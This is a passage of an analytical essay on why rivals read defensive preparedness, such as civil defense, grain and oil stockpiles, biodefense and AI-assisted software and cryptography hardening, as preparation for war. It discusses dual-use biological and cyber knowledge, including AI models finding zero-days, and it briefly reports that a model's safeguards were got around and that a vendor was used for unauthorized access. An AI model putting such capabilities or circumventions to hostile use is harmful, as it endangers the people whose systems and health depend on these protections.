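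Szijjártó also had a political purpose, as he was attacking EU aid to Ukraine and demanding to know where the money had gone. TASS told readers in its opening sentence that the supplies were for an armed conflict with Russia and left out every other hazard. Checking the strategy shows that this is a distortion, but it does not establish whether Szijjártó or Orbán believed what they said.

The strategy's section on civil-military cooperation could more easily be read as war preparation. The Commission wants "dual-use by design", meaning that planners should consider military as well as civilian needs when they invest in transport, communications, stockpiles and medical supplies. Governments building roads and railways on the main European network are to consider making them strong enough for NATO's troops and equipment. The Commission also mentions joint planning for mass evacuations.

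A Russian general has good reason to care about bridges that can carry tanks, because tanks could cross them either to defend Estonia or to advance toward Russia. Three days of bottled water has no comparable military use. The scenario in the EU strategy is an armed attack on a member state, in which the armed forces would need civilian help to keep the country running. This is good evidence that the EU takes the possibility of war seriously, but weak evidence that it would start one, because it would need the same bridges just to reinforce its eastern members.

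Russian diplomats have also used the pace of Western preparations as an argument. Iulia Zhdanova, who led Russia's delegation to arms control talks in Vienna, accused the West of "stoking up a pre-war mood of panic". In her statement *Special military operation to demilitarize and denazify Ukraine*, Zhdanova (2025) asked why NATO would not be fully ready until 2035 if it expected a Russian attack by 2030, meaning to show that the threat was invented. Slow preparation may also reflect limited budgets, but if it is evidence of anything, it is also evidence against a planned Western attack. American agencies reasoned similarly about the pace of Soviet civil defense in 1976.

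The European Commission went ahead with the policy despite the accusations of March 2025, and in July it sent EU governments its stockpiling plan, *Stratégia EÚ pre vytváranie zásob* (2025) in the Slovak version.

### Taiwan's drills

China claims Taiwan as its own territory and has never renounced using force to take it. Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, has responded with a program of "whole-of-society resilience". In September 2025 his government published a civil defense handbook that, like the Swedish brochure, told people to treat any report of surrender as false.

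Taiwan's drills have become more ambitious. AsiaOne's *Inside Taiwan's nightmare scenario* (2026) describes an exercise in which more than 370 government and military officials work through a scenario where China blockades the island, exploits an earthquake, hijacks television broadcasts and finally invades. Analysts quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Mobilization drills to build resilience against China threats* (2026) expected August's civil drills to be more closely integrated with the annual Han Kuang military exercise than the previous year's drills had been. The authorities also slowed mobile internet service in parts of the island.

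Beijing responded on August 14, 2026. According to China Military's *Taiwan's DPP authorities spread panic via war drills* (2026), a defense ministry spokesperson accused Taiwan's ruling party of spreading panic about a possible war and called Han Kuang "a bluff and a waste of money and manpower". The spokesperson added that the party's pursuit of independence would never succeed. This charge differed from the one Americans had made against the Soviet Union, because nobody suggested that Taiwan was about to attack China, and Beijing would have little reason to fear an exercise it considered a bluff.

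A more serious version of Beijing's complaint does resemble the American argument of the 1970s. China tries to deter Taiwan from declaring independence by threatening blockade or invasion. If Taiwan could endure a long blockade, the threat would be weaker and a future Taiwanese government might take more political risks. Taiwan's resilience could therefore reduce China's leverage even though it poses no danger to Chinese cities. The strong reply is that Taiwan would be protecting itself against a Chinese attack, and Beijing could remove much of the need for the drills by making fewer threats.

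In AsiaOne's *Taiwan's preparations to face a Chinese attack are not a provocation* (2026), Lin Fei-fan, who oversees Taiwan's resilience program, rejected the charge of provocation. He pointed out that Taiwan sends no warships or aircraft into China's waters or airspace, while China test-fires missiles in the strait. This difference in military conduct is better evidence of who is threatening whom than either side's stockpiles. Lin also said that all of China's preparations had one goal, "military aggression and external expansion", but that claim is too broad, since some Chinese preparations, like some Taiwanese ones, would also be useful in an earthquake.

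CommonWealth Magazine's *Taiwan Should Test Its Resilience Plans Until They Break* (2026) credited Taiwan's 2026 exercises with significant progress in building the underlying systems and called for the next exercises to stress-test those systems.

### Public accusations and private beliefs

Historians can be fairly sure that many of the alarmed American officials of the 1970s were sincere, because they expressed the same fears in classified dissents that they did not expect the public to read. No comparable record is available for Zakharova or the Chinese defense ministry. Outsiders can instead look at whether a government acts on its stated fears. A government that believed a program was the prelude to an attack would probably move forces, raise alert levels or start protecting its own people. None of the statements above announced any such step in response to a brochure or a drill. Zhdanova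 did say that Russia was taking "all necessary measures", but she was talking about NATO's military plans.

This test also has limits. A frightened government may hide its response, and people can come to believe propaganda that was first spread because it was useful, as Soviets may have done with the story of FEMA's tanks.

The Nordic, European and Taiwanese cases cannot show how often protective programs cause alarm, because they are well known partly for the objections they drew. Suppose governments ran 200 preparedness programs and rivals denounced 10 of them. A researcher who searched for denunciations might find those 10, come across two programs that no rival had denounced, and conclude that rivals denounce five programs in six, when the true figure would be one in 20.

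Coverage varies even within Russia. Moskva 24's *В Финляндии гражданам разошлют брошюры о подготовке к ЧС* (2026) reported Finland's planned brochures under a headline that mentions preparing for emergencies but not war. A search for accusations could easily miss that story, so a fair study would start with a list of programs and then look for reactions to each, noting where there were none.

### Chinese stockpiles and the American reading

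China is harder to judge because it has nuclear weapons and a large navy and claims Taiwan, so a protective program could plausibly support an attack. In the March 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article "Xi Jinping Says He Is Preparing China for War", the journalist John Pomfret and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, cited Xi's speeches, new air-raid shelters near Taiwan and new National Defense Mobilization offices across the country. Mike Studeman, a former head of American naval intelligence, made a similar case in *War on the Rocks* in April 2024, also citing China's stockpiles and its efforts to withstand sanctions.

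China has less than a fifth of the world's people but, by U.S. Department of Agriculture estimates, holds about half of the world's wheat stocks and more than 60 percent of its corn stocks. Outside estimates in 2025 put China's crude oil stocks at roughly 1.2 to 1.4 billion barrels. The country was importing about 11 million barrels a day, so those stocks could replace all imports for about 110 to 130 days. If rationing halved the need for imported oil, they would last seven or eight months.

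The best argument that China's measures are preparation for war is that some of them would weaken the American response to an attack on Taiwan. Short of fighting on the Chinese mainland, the main American options would be to sink the invasion fleet, cut off seaborne oil and food, and impose financial sanctions. Stockpiles of grain and oil reduce the threat of a blockade, and China's own cross-border payment system reduces the threat of sanctions. American officials have also said that Xi ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. In this view, the stockpiles and mobilization offices are the civilian part of a military plan, and a leader who expected to outlast a blockade would be more willing to risk one.

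There is also a strong case that China's preparations are ordinary insurance. Tens of millions of Chinese died in the famine of 1959 to 1961, and the Communist Party has treated grain as a matter of survival ever since. Some of the grain accumulated because the government bought crops at high prices to support farmers. China imports more than 70 percent of its crude oil, and much of it passes through straits that the American navy could close. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, which gave any government on bad terms with Washington a reason to prepare for sanctions. Many local mobilization offices also took over existing civil air defense offices, so a count of new offices overstates the expansion.

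A purely defensive state would do much of the stockpiling that China has done. Members of the International Energy Agency, most of them rich democracies, must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and China's are only somewhat larger. China's share of the world's grain stocks is much harder to match elsewhere. If a China planning war would build such reserves 90 percent of the time and a cautious China 70 percent, an analyst who began with a 10 percent belief in a planned war should raise it to 12.5 percent. A more suspicious analyst, who also began at 10 percent but thought a cautious China would build them only 45 percent of the time, should raise it to about 18 percent.

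China's oil stocks would help it through a blockade that followed its own invasion of Taiwan, but also through a blockade started by the United States or a war in the Persian Gulf. This makes them a poor warning signal. They also reveal little about timing, because adding a billion barrels at a million barrels a day takes almost three years, and Beijing could not do most of the stockpiling in the weeks before an attack. A sudden recall of ships and money from abroad would be much more informative.

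The United States would find it fairly hard to offset China's stockpiles. A longer blockade would require more ships and more patience from allies, and bombing the oil storage tanks would mean attacking the mainland. But stored oil cannot replace the export orders that keep Chinese factories working. The stockpiles therefore give China more time to withstand pressure, but do not make it immune. How useful that time is depends on how long Xi thinks a war would last.

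China could reassure others somewhat by publishing regular figures for its oil reserves, as many oil importers do, but it keeps much of this information secret. Secrecy would suit a government planning an attack, but it would also suit a cautious one, because a blockading navy could use the figures to estimate how long it had to wait, and oil traders could use them to see when China needed to buy.

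The American analysts are therefore right that China's reserves would make a war over Taiwan easier for it to endure. The stockpiled grain and oil are good evidence that Beijing thinks it could face a blockade or severe sanctions, but poor evidence that it has decided to do something that would bring them on. Bill Burns, then director of the CIA, drew a similar distinction in 2023 when he said that Xi's instruction to be ready by 2027 did not mean he had decided to invade.

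## Biodefense read as weapons work, and what AI changes

Biodefense means detection, vaccines, treatments and protective equipment against deliberate, accidental or natural outbreaks. It is harder to distinguish from preparation for war than China's stores of grain and oil are. Wheat can't be used as a weapon, but scientists who test a vaccine may need to handle the germ it protects against, and they learn things that would also be useful to a weapons designer.

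The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, separates biodefense from weapons work by purpose. Governments may keep germs and toxins for protective or other peaceful purposes, but not for weapons. The British draft had also banned research on biological weapons and provided for on-site inspection, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions.

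### Why outsiders cannot easily tell

Vaccine makers grow germs in quantity, with equipment that a weapons program could also use. Gregory Koblentz, a scholar of biological weapons, wrote on the book site Rorotoko that offensive programs lack signs that outsiders can easily detect. The Soviet leadership bunkers were visible from space. But a weapons laboratory in a city could look like any other building, even in a sharp satellite photograph, as Christian Enemark pointed out in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* (2006).

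Secrecy adds to the problem. A government that discovers a germ its vaccine cannot stop has good reason to keep the finding secret, because publishing it would help an attacker. But a weapons program would also do secret research into how germs defeat vaccines.

Protecting soldiers against a disease can look like preparing to attack with it, since a state that planned to use the disease would want its own soldiers immune first. According to Enemark, American officers became more worried about Iraqi anthrax before the 1991 Gulf War partly because captured Iraqi soldiers had antibodies against it. The worry was reasonable, since Iraq did have a biological weapons program. But immunity in an army suggests only that someone expects exposure, not which side would cause it. The United States vaccinated many of its own troops against anthrax for the same war, and Iraq did not use its biological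 weapons.

Jonathan Tucker, in *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004), called the result a "biological security dilemma", and Malet (2012) connects such a dilemma with the convention's permission for defensive research. Most biodefense does not raise this dilemma. Enemark considered detectors, air filters, hospital equipment and training clearly benign, but he was concerned about threat assessment, in which scientists explore what an attacker could do so that they can prepare countermeasures.

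### The Soviet program

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its offensive biological weapons program. The government destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the plants. Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet Central Committee under Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the Soviet program at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

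The program had 40 to 50 facilities. Some belonged to the military, and others to the ministries of agriculture and health or to Biopreparat, an organization disguised as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start large-scale production within a year if the leadership expected a major war with the United States.

Many people in the Soviet biological weapons program thought the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, a scientist in the program who later defected, wrote that "we didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement". Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed had all attended KGB briefings, where officers told them the United States was still developing biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister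 toured former American weapons facilities and complained that the visit was superficial.

The heads of the KGB and military intelligence probably knew that the American program was over. Zilinskas thinks they had seen raw reports showing this but did not necessarily pass them on. Until mid-1971, the FBI and the U.S. Army had encouraged Soviet suspicion by using a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American program, without telling the White House or the CIA. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that the false reports did not affect the decision to break the treaty. The Central Committee papers he obtained never mention them, but those papers date from 1986 and later.

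Domestic ambitions explain at least as much. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetic engineering, where the Soviet Union was far behind. He supposedly said that the party would pay for one weapon but not for ten medicines. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program, had to answer colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made the program unnecessary. Both men benefited from arguing that the Americans were applying the new biology to weapons. Hines's witnesses described similar pressures behind the overproduction of missiles.

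Fear of the United States cannot explain the whole program. A cautious state might have studied what an enemy could do, but it would not have needed plants to mass-produce the weapons. As Zilinskas notes, secrecy also removed any deterrent value the program might have had. The weapons would therefore have been useful mainly after a war had begun. This does not show that Brezhnev meant to start one. Leitenberg found that Soviet delivery systems could reach no part of the United States except Alaska, and concluded that the likely targets were NATO forces, Europe and China.

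Suspicion of the Soviet Union was therefore correct, but in 1976 Team B directed much of it at civil defense, which was the wrong program. Americans could photograph or read about the shelters and evacuation plans, and these broke no treaty. The biological weapons program violated a treaty but looked like a pharmaceutical business.

The hidden program is also a reason for caution about Soviet testimony. Zilinskas searched the two volumes of interviews by Hines and his colleagues and did not find the words "biology" or "biological." Very few officers were cleared to know about the program, so the witnesses may not have known about it. But if cooperative, well-placed men could leave out something that large, their silence about plans to exploit civil defense is weaker evidence than it seems.

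In 1989 the director of one of the laboratories defected to Britain. American and British officials pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister about the program as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo documents prove that Gorbachev knew about it, but he repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin, the first Russian president, admitted it in 1992. After Vladimir Putin took over, Russian officials went back to describing the work as purely defensive.

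### The American projects disclosed in 2001

On September 4, 2001, the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects:

- In Clear Vision, a CIA contractor built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs.
- In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency assembled a small production plant from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. It produced only harmless substitutes for anthrax.
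- In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.

The American government had good reasons for this work. The Soviet program had been real, and Russia's military laboratories were still closed to outsiders. The CIA feared that the bomblet was for sale but had failed to buy one. Russia had not handed over the anthrax strain. Victoria Clarke, the Pentagon's spokeswoman, said government lawyers had reviewed the projects and all the work was consistent with American treaty obligations (Disarmament Diplomacy, *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research*, 2001).

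The bomblet was the hardest to defend legally. The convention allows germs that have a protective purpose, but it separately bans equipment designed to deliver them for hostile use. Enemark compared this to a man who stirs paint with a rifle. His intention is peaceful, but the rifle is still designed to fire bullets. James Leonard, who had led the American negotiators, explained that an exception for defense would have let governments build all the components of a weapon. Officials could reply that the copy had no fuse and that the testers used harmless germs.

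Enemark thought the anthrax plan came closer to being permissible, because it copied a threat already known to exist. Alexander Gorbovsky, an official at Russia's Munitions Agency, disagreed. He said the ban allowed states to develop vaccines but not a new strain of anthrax.

Tucker wrote that if Iran had conducted the same projects in secret, Washington would almost certainly have accused it of breaking the treaty. A European official quoted in Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* made the same point and feared that other countries could now more easily pass off weapons work as biodefense. The comparison with Iran is fair, because the projects looked innocent to people who already trusted the United States.

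Foreign governments said little in public. Brugger found that European states stayed silent, and Leonard predicted that an arguable violation would not become a big issue unless somebody took it up for other reasons. But according to an account published by the Acronym Institute, American allies said privately that they would have protested openly if the attacks of September 11 had not come a week later.

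Tucker also reports that some classified biodefense work under President Clinton went ahead without the full knowledge of the National Security Council staff. If the president's staff did not know about a project, a foreign analyst could hardly treat it as evidence of what the president intended.

After anthrax letters killed five Americans in autumn 2001, civilian biodefense spending rose from $414 million that year to a requested $7.6 billion for fiscal 2005. The government also planned a national center for threat assessment. Its deputy director listed the center's tasks, and Enemark thought the list could equally describe an offensive program. Klotz and Sylvester argue that the race for countermeasures may have made international cooperation harder and a bioterrorist attack more likely. Enemark expected other countries to imitate the American work, but he named no state that had begun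 a weapons program because of it.

### Russia's accusations about Ukraine

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of running military biological programs in Ukrainian laboratories. The laboratories had received American money through a program that grew out of efforts to secure former Soviet weapons and dangerous materials. On March 11, Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, told the Security Council that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programs.

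Russia then used the convention's procedures. UN News' *UN still sees no sign of biological weapons in Ukraine* reports that a formal consultation ended without consensus. Russia also filed a complaint under Article VI, which no state had invoked before. Nakamitsu's deputy, Adedeji Ebo, repeated in October that the United Nations knew of no such program. He added that it had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate.

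On November 2 the Council rejected Russia's proposal for a commission of inquiry. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* records that Russia and China voted for it, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. One abstaining member said the allegations lacked evidence.

An organization's statement that it knows of no weapons program does not clear anyone if the organization cannot investigate. But Russia had made the accusation, so it needed to support it. Any country with dangerous diseases has reason to keep laboratories that study them, so finding such a laboratory hardly helps an observer tell public health work from weapons work. Delivery devices, or production far beyond medical needs, would be much stronger evidence.

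Russia renewed the charge in June 2026. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Alexei Rtishchev cited documents released by Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence. The Russian ministry said the documents indicated that American authorities had concealed information about the laboratories. Rtishchev said they included a map of sites where scientists had studied plague, anthrax and other diseases. In *Russia Hopes for Concrete Moves From US on Biolabs It Funds* (2026), Zakharova of the foreign ministry told Sputnik she hoped the United States would "finally dare to disclose all the existing facts".

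Even by Rtishchev's account, the documents concern concealment and the study of dangerous germs, neither of which is a weapon. Whether Russian officials believe the accusation or only find it useful, any American concealment would have helped them, just as the undeclared projects of 2001 had damaged Washington's credibility about its biodefense.

### What AI adds

AI makes biological skill more widely available. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a study in which language models outperformed 94 percent of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. AI systems could also design proteins that bind to human targets far more effectively than natural ones, and the number of AI tools for biology was growing. The update called the evidence that AI could help people make weapons limited and contested, partly because laboratory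 tests may not capture the difficulty of real weapons work. General-purpose models have improved considerably since then.

A vaccine developer also needs to fix failed experiments and design proteins. The same AI system can therefore serve both vaccine and weapons work, as the same laboratory always could. *Bold New Bioweapons*, from INSS at the American National Defense University, calls for AI-assisted threat detection and for biodefense that can adapt to new diseases. This recommendation does not show how well such systems work. Even if AI designs a vaccine in a day, people still have to test and manufacture it.

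AI could also make threat assessment less provocative but harder to check. Scientists at Los Alamos once simulated a smallpox attack on a city. Enemark thought the simulation broke no treaty, although its results could have helped a terrorist. If AI models could predict which vaccines would fail, a government would have less reason to make new germs or build copies of foreign bombs. But checking what scientists have asked a computer is harder for an inspector than spotting the tanks in a production plant.

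Faster vaccine design could help either an attacker or its victim. Suppose an attacker has secretly protected itself, and its victim needs 300 days to develop and distribute a vaccine. If AI cut that time to 60 days, the attacker's advantage would last only a fifth as long. But if only the attacker had the faster method, it could prepare in weeks, and its rivals would have less time to notice. Gouré raised a similar worry about Soviet shelters.

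Commercial interests add to the ambiguity. INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* argues that governments have an incentive to be vague when biological manufacturing and biodefense are closely connected. A country building large, flexible drug factories may want to lead a profitable industry, prepare for a pandemic and have a wartime reserve all at once.

### Protection for everyone and protection for one side

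Biodefense measures differ in how much they would help a state that planned to attack. The judgments in the table are inferences from how each measure works.

| Measure | Who benefits | Use to an attacker | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak detection with published results | Every country that uses the data | Little, since it could expose the attack | The data |
| Clean indoor air | People in the treated buildings | Some, if other countries lack it | Building rules and equipment |
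| Declared vaccine stocks | The country's own people first | Some | Types and quantities |
| Hidden vaccine stocks | Whomever the government chooses | Potentially large | Very little |

Clean indoor air is reassuring because it works against many airborne diseases, including ordinary influenza, so it is useful even if nobody attacks. Installing filters across a country would take years and be hard to hide, and a rival could buy similar equipment.

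Outbreak detection is reassuring only if governments share the results. ORF Middle East notes that people can also use the tools and knowledge for genetic monitoring of diseases to cause harm. A monitoring network that reported only to one country's military would not help neighboring countries and might worry them.

A cautious government could have reasons to hide some details of its vaccine stocks, since a full list would show an attacker which diseases they don't cover. It has less reason to hide that the stocks exist. A government could not secretly vaccinate 100 million people against a disease that was not spreading, but it might be able to secretly vaccinate an army or a few thousand officials. If a rival discovered a sudden campaign to do this in a calm period, the campaign would be much stronger evidence of a planned attack than a warehouse of vaccine. It would be weaker evidence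 in a crisis, as would the sudden evacuation of a city.

### Would one-sided protection be destabilizing?

A contagious disease can spread back to the country that released it. If the disease would kill 2 percent of an unprotected population, a country of 100 million could lose 2 million of its own people. If everyone there had received a vaccine that prevented 95 percent of those deaths, it would lose 100,000. Protecting only one side could therefore remove a reason not to attack.

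Few writers seem to have argued directly that one-sided biodefense would be destabilizing. Enemark came close when he wrote that a suspicious adversary might see new drugs and vaccines as cover for a first strike, but he was describing the adversary's perception. Writers on advanced AI make broader claims. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that expects AI to produce defenses against weapons of mass destruction strong enough to undermine mutually assured destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), warn that leaders might take preventive action if a rival seemed about to gain a monopoly on strategic power through AI. Neither argument is about vaccines, so applying either to biodefense is an inference. It follows the reasoning that led Jervis to class city defenses as offensive.

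The inference from resilience to war preparation is weaker for vaccines than for shelters. Vaccines don't protect a population from nuclear weapons, so biodefense leaves assured destruction intact. A nuclear-armed country that suffered a biological attack could still retaliate if it knew who was responsible. A country could also offset a rival's new vaccine by developing its own, without building any weapons.

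One-sided protection would be most dangerous if the victim could not identify the attacker. *Bold New Bioweapons* argues that traditional deterrence does not work against an attacker who can plausibly deny responsibility. Fear of harming its own people might then be one of the few things restraining a government, and a secret vaccine would reduce that fear. Better ways to trace an outbreak to its source would help restore deterrence and would be useful to every country not planning an attack.

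### Declarations, data and shared vaccines

Members of the convention agreed in 1986 to exchange annual declarations about their biological work, and expanded the exchange in 1991. The declarations cover high-containment laboratories, biodefense programs, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. Enemark found that few countries submitted them and that the quality was poor. The United States, which presented its declarations as a model, had left out all three projects disclosed in 2001. The Soviet Union was still running its secret program when the exchange began.

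A stronger system, a draft protocol with compulsory declarations, site visits and investigations of suspicious outbreaks, failed in 2001. Donald Mahley, the American ambassador, rejected it in a statement quoted by Dando and Whitby (2025), arguing that it would neither improve verification nor do much to deter cheating. Clarke said the protocol would make biodefense very hard. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, most other countries thought it could increase confidence and still protect legitimate secrets. Both sides had a point, because inspectors might never find a hidden weapons laboratory but could still show that a laboratory open to them was not doing weapons work.

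Russia's experience after 1992 supports this. American and European aid for converting Biopreparat's facilities gave foreigners access, and Leitenberg wrote that this access provided assurance that the sites were doing legitimate work. Russia had also promised to open its military laboratories, but the talks over how collapsed in 1996. Those laboratories were still closed when Zilinskas wrote in 2016, and he still suspected them.

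Tucker proposed that the United States declare all its biodefense projects, including classified ones, and withhold only sensitive technical details. He also recommended joint research with allies and eventually with Russia. Work with allies would do little to reassure Moscow or Beijing. Work with Russia had already begun. In August 2001 a Russian institute asked its government for permission to send the modified anthrax strain to the United States, but three years later Tucker reported that Moscow was refusing to share it.

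AI gives governments more to declare. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that states will want assurances that their rivals' AI development will not threaten their security or upset the balance of power. It proposes building guarantees into the hardware that AI runs on. Inspectors might be able to use such hardware to confirm that a developer had kept to an agreed limit, but they would find it much harder to establish whether a biologist's question to an AI system was defensive.

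Sharing a vaccine would be better evidence of peaceful intent than declaring a list of laboratories, because a state that planned to use a disease would not want its enemy protected. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival starts with a 10 percent belief that a country plans a biological attack. If an aggressor would publish the list 80 percent of the time and a cautious state 90 percent, publishing it lowers that belief to about 9 percent. If an aggressor would share the relevant vaccine only 5 percent of the time and a cautious state 50 percent, sharing it lowers the belief to about 1 percent. The vaccine result applies only to that disease, since a government could share one vaccine and hide another.

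Governments have not yet agreed on how to share pathogen samples and the benefits that come from them, even for natural pandemics. WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) reports that member states finished an eighth round of talks in September 2026 with progress but no final agreement.

Enemark suggested a less provocative alternative to threat assessment. Scientists could develop treatments that work against many diseases, and governments could build the capacity to identify and counter new ones quickly. AI-assisted vaccine design would suit this approach, since nobody would have to create a new germ to prepare for it. If rival countries both had this capacity, each would also have less to fear from the other's hidden stocks.

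## AI-assisted hardening of software, networks and data centers

Testing and manufacturing a vaccine takes months, but a software company can send a repair to millions of computers within days, and extra copies cost almost nothing. Software repairs should therefore be among the easiest kinds of protection to share. But anyone who finds a flaw learns how to break in as well as what to fix.

### Who repairs first

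In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it found thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to a program's own developers. One had been in an operating system known for its security for 27 years. Anthropic engineers with no security training could use the model to look for such flaws. At the time of the announcement, 99 percent of the flaws still had no defense.

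Until developers fix such flaws, the model's owner can protect its own computers and knows how to get into other people's. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which let selected partners use it for defense. IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing aims to reshape IT cybersecurity* describes access for more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and a promise to share what the partners learned with the whole industry. Fortune (2026) reported that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, eventually got access.

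Repairs made with the restricted model can reach people who have no access to it. If a Glasswing partner fixes a popular web browser, people in Beijing who use that browser get the fix too. But the programs that Chinese companies write for Chinese power stations don't get these fixes. The restriction may also be short-lived. Just Security argued that it "only buys time", because Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months and at least one group had already gained unauthorized access to Mythos through a vendor.

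In June the American government widened the gap by ordering Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic believed the reason was the discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). The company withdrew both models from everyone. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported that two weeks later the government let more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions use Mythos 5. For a short time, these organizations could use the model to find and fix flaws while foreign ones could not.

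Many systems remain exposed even after a repair is available for everyone to download. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes "patch lag", the delay before operators install a repair, which can last years or decades in critical infrastructure. Some systems cannot be stopped for the installation, and others depend on software whose maker has gone out of business. The published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was.

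The finder's timing therefore matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that the finder needs 30 days to repair its own systems and everyone else needs 90 days after learning of the flaw.

| What the finder does | Others finish repairs | Time when only the finder is safe | When criminals can learn of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | Day 90 | 60 days | Day 0 |
| Repairs its own systems, then publishes | Day 120 | 90 days | Day 30 |
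| Shares the repair privately at once, publishes on day 90 | Day 90 | 60 days | Day 90, unless someone leaks it |
| Never tells anyone | Only if they find the flaw themselves | No fixed limit | Not from the finder |

Private sharing protects a rival as quickly as immediate publication does, and it reveals less to criminals. But it gives the rival a month in which it could attack the finder. A cautious finder might therefore wait until day 30 to share, and outsiders could not distinguish that delay from an attempt to gain an advantage.

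### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that are too hard for an eavesdropper to solve. Quantum computers could solve some of these problems if engineers can build large enough ones. Governments have therefore been moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems.

On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) told owners, operators and vendors of the most sensitive American government networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. The agency's new reason was that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. In its guidance, the agency told operators to find and remove several cryptographic methods, including some widely used to secure websites, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The same day, in a calmer joint statement, NSA and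 two other government offices reported no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They had brought forward the switch of their own systems, previously several years away, to the first half of 2027, and critical systems would finish sooner. The official American post-quantum standards did not have these weaknesses.

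British officials confirmed that the discovery was real and affected cryptography in current use, but saw "no immediate threat", according to a report in The Register quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Their assessment supports the American message that the weaknesses exist and that there was time to act.

A foreign intelligence officer could still find the episode alarming. The NSA intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, and it knew about the weaknesses before the public did. If it could exploit them, it could read other countries' messages while American agencies moved to safer methods. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. The United States could do the same, and a foreign government that switched to safer methods would not protect messages already recorded. The joint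 statement also opened with several paragraphs about American leadership in AI, which a reader as suspicious as Team B could take as a statement of aims.

The public warning, however, makes the episode look much more like defense than like preparation for an attack. An agency that cared only about reading foreign messages would have kept quiet, because it loses access whenever a foreign network switches to stronger encryption, and any government can adopt the public post-quantum standards. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the NSA had to reach a great many contractors and could hardly have done so in secret. But Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Apple, Google, Microsoft and five other companies urged all organizations to switch, which a country that wanted to keep others exposed would not have welcomed. The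 episode does not show whether the NSA also exploited the weaknesses in the meantime.

The head start may also be small. According to the joint statement, "American labs are not the only research labs". The Chinese company MiniMax says its latest internal model found previously unknown flaws in cryptographic designs and turned several theoretical attacks into ones that run in seconds or minutes, as reported in *OpenAI与Anthropic发现密码体系缺陷 呼吁后量子密码迁移* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic find flaws in cryptographic systems, call for post-quantum migration").

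China is also choosing new encryption standards. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes an international competition for which China published 119 proposals in September and invited researchers anywhere to attack them. In two months, researchers at a Finnish and a Chinese university compiled 556 security findings. Chinese AI models helped with 63 of them, 25 of which the researchers rated critical. This way of building a defense is reassuring because foreigners can check it. Being open about flaws is also much easier here than it was for the American companies, since nobody relies on the Chinese proposals yet and publishing a flaw in one exposes no one.

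### What Chinese officials objected to

Chinese complaints about AI models that find software flaws began well before December. In the spring, ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* collected Chinese reactions to Anthropic's restricted release, including the jibe "collecting protection money makes money too". By August, officials in Beijing saw such models as potential offensive weapons and wondered why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

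At the end of that month, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster set terms for talks with Washington. It called for the participants to jointly draw a clear distinction between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). It also called for proof that American AI companies followed the same safety, disclosure and audit rules.

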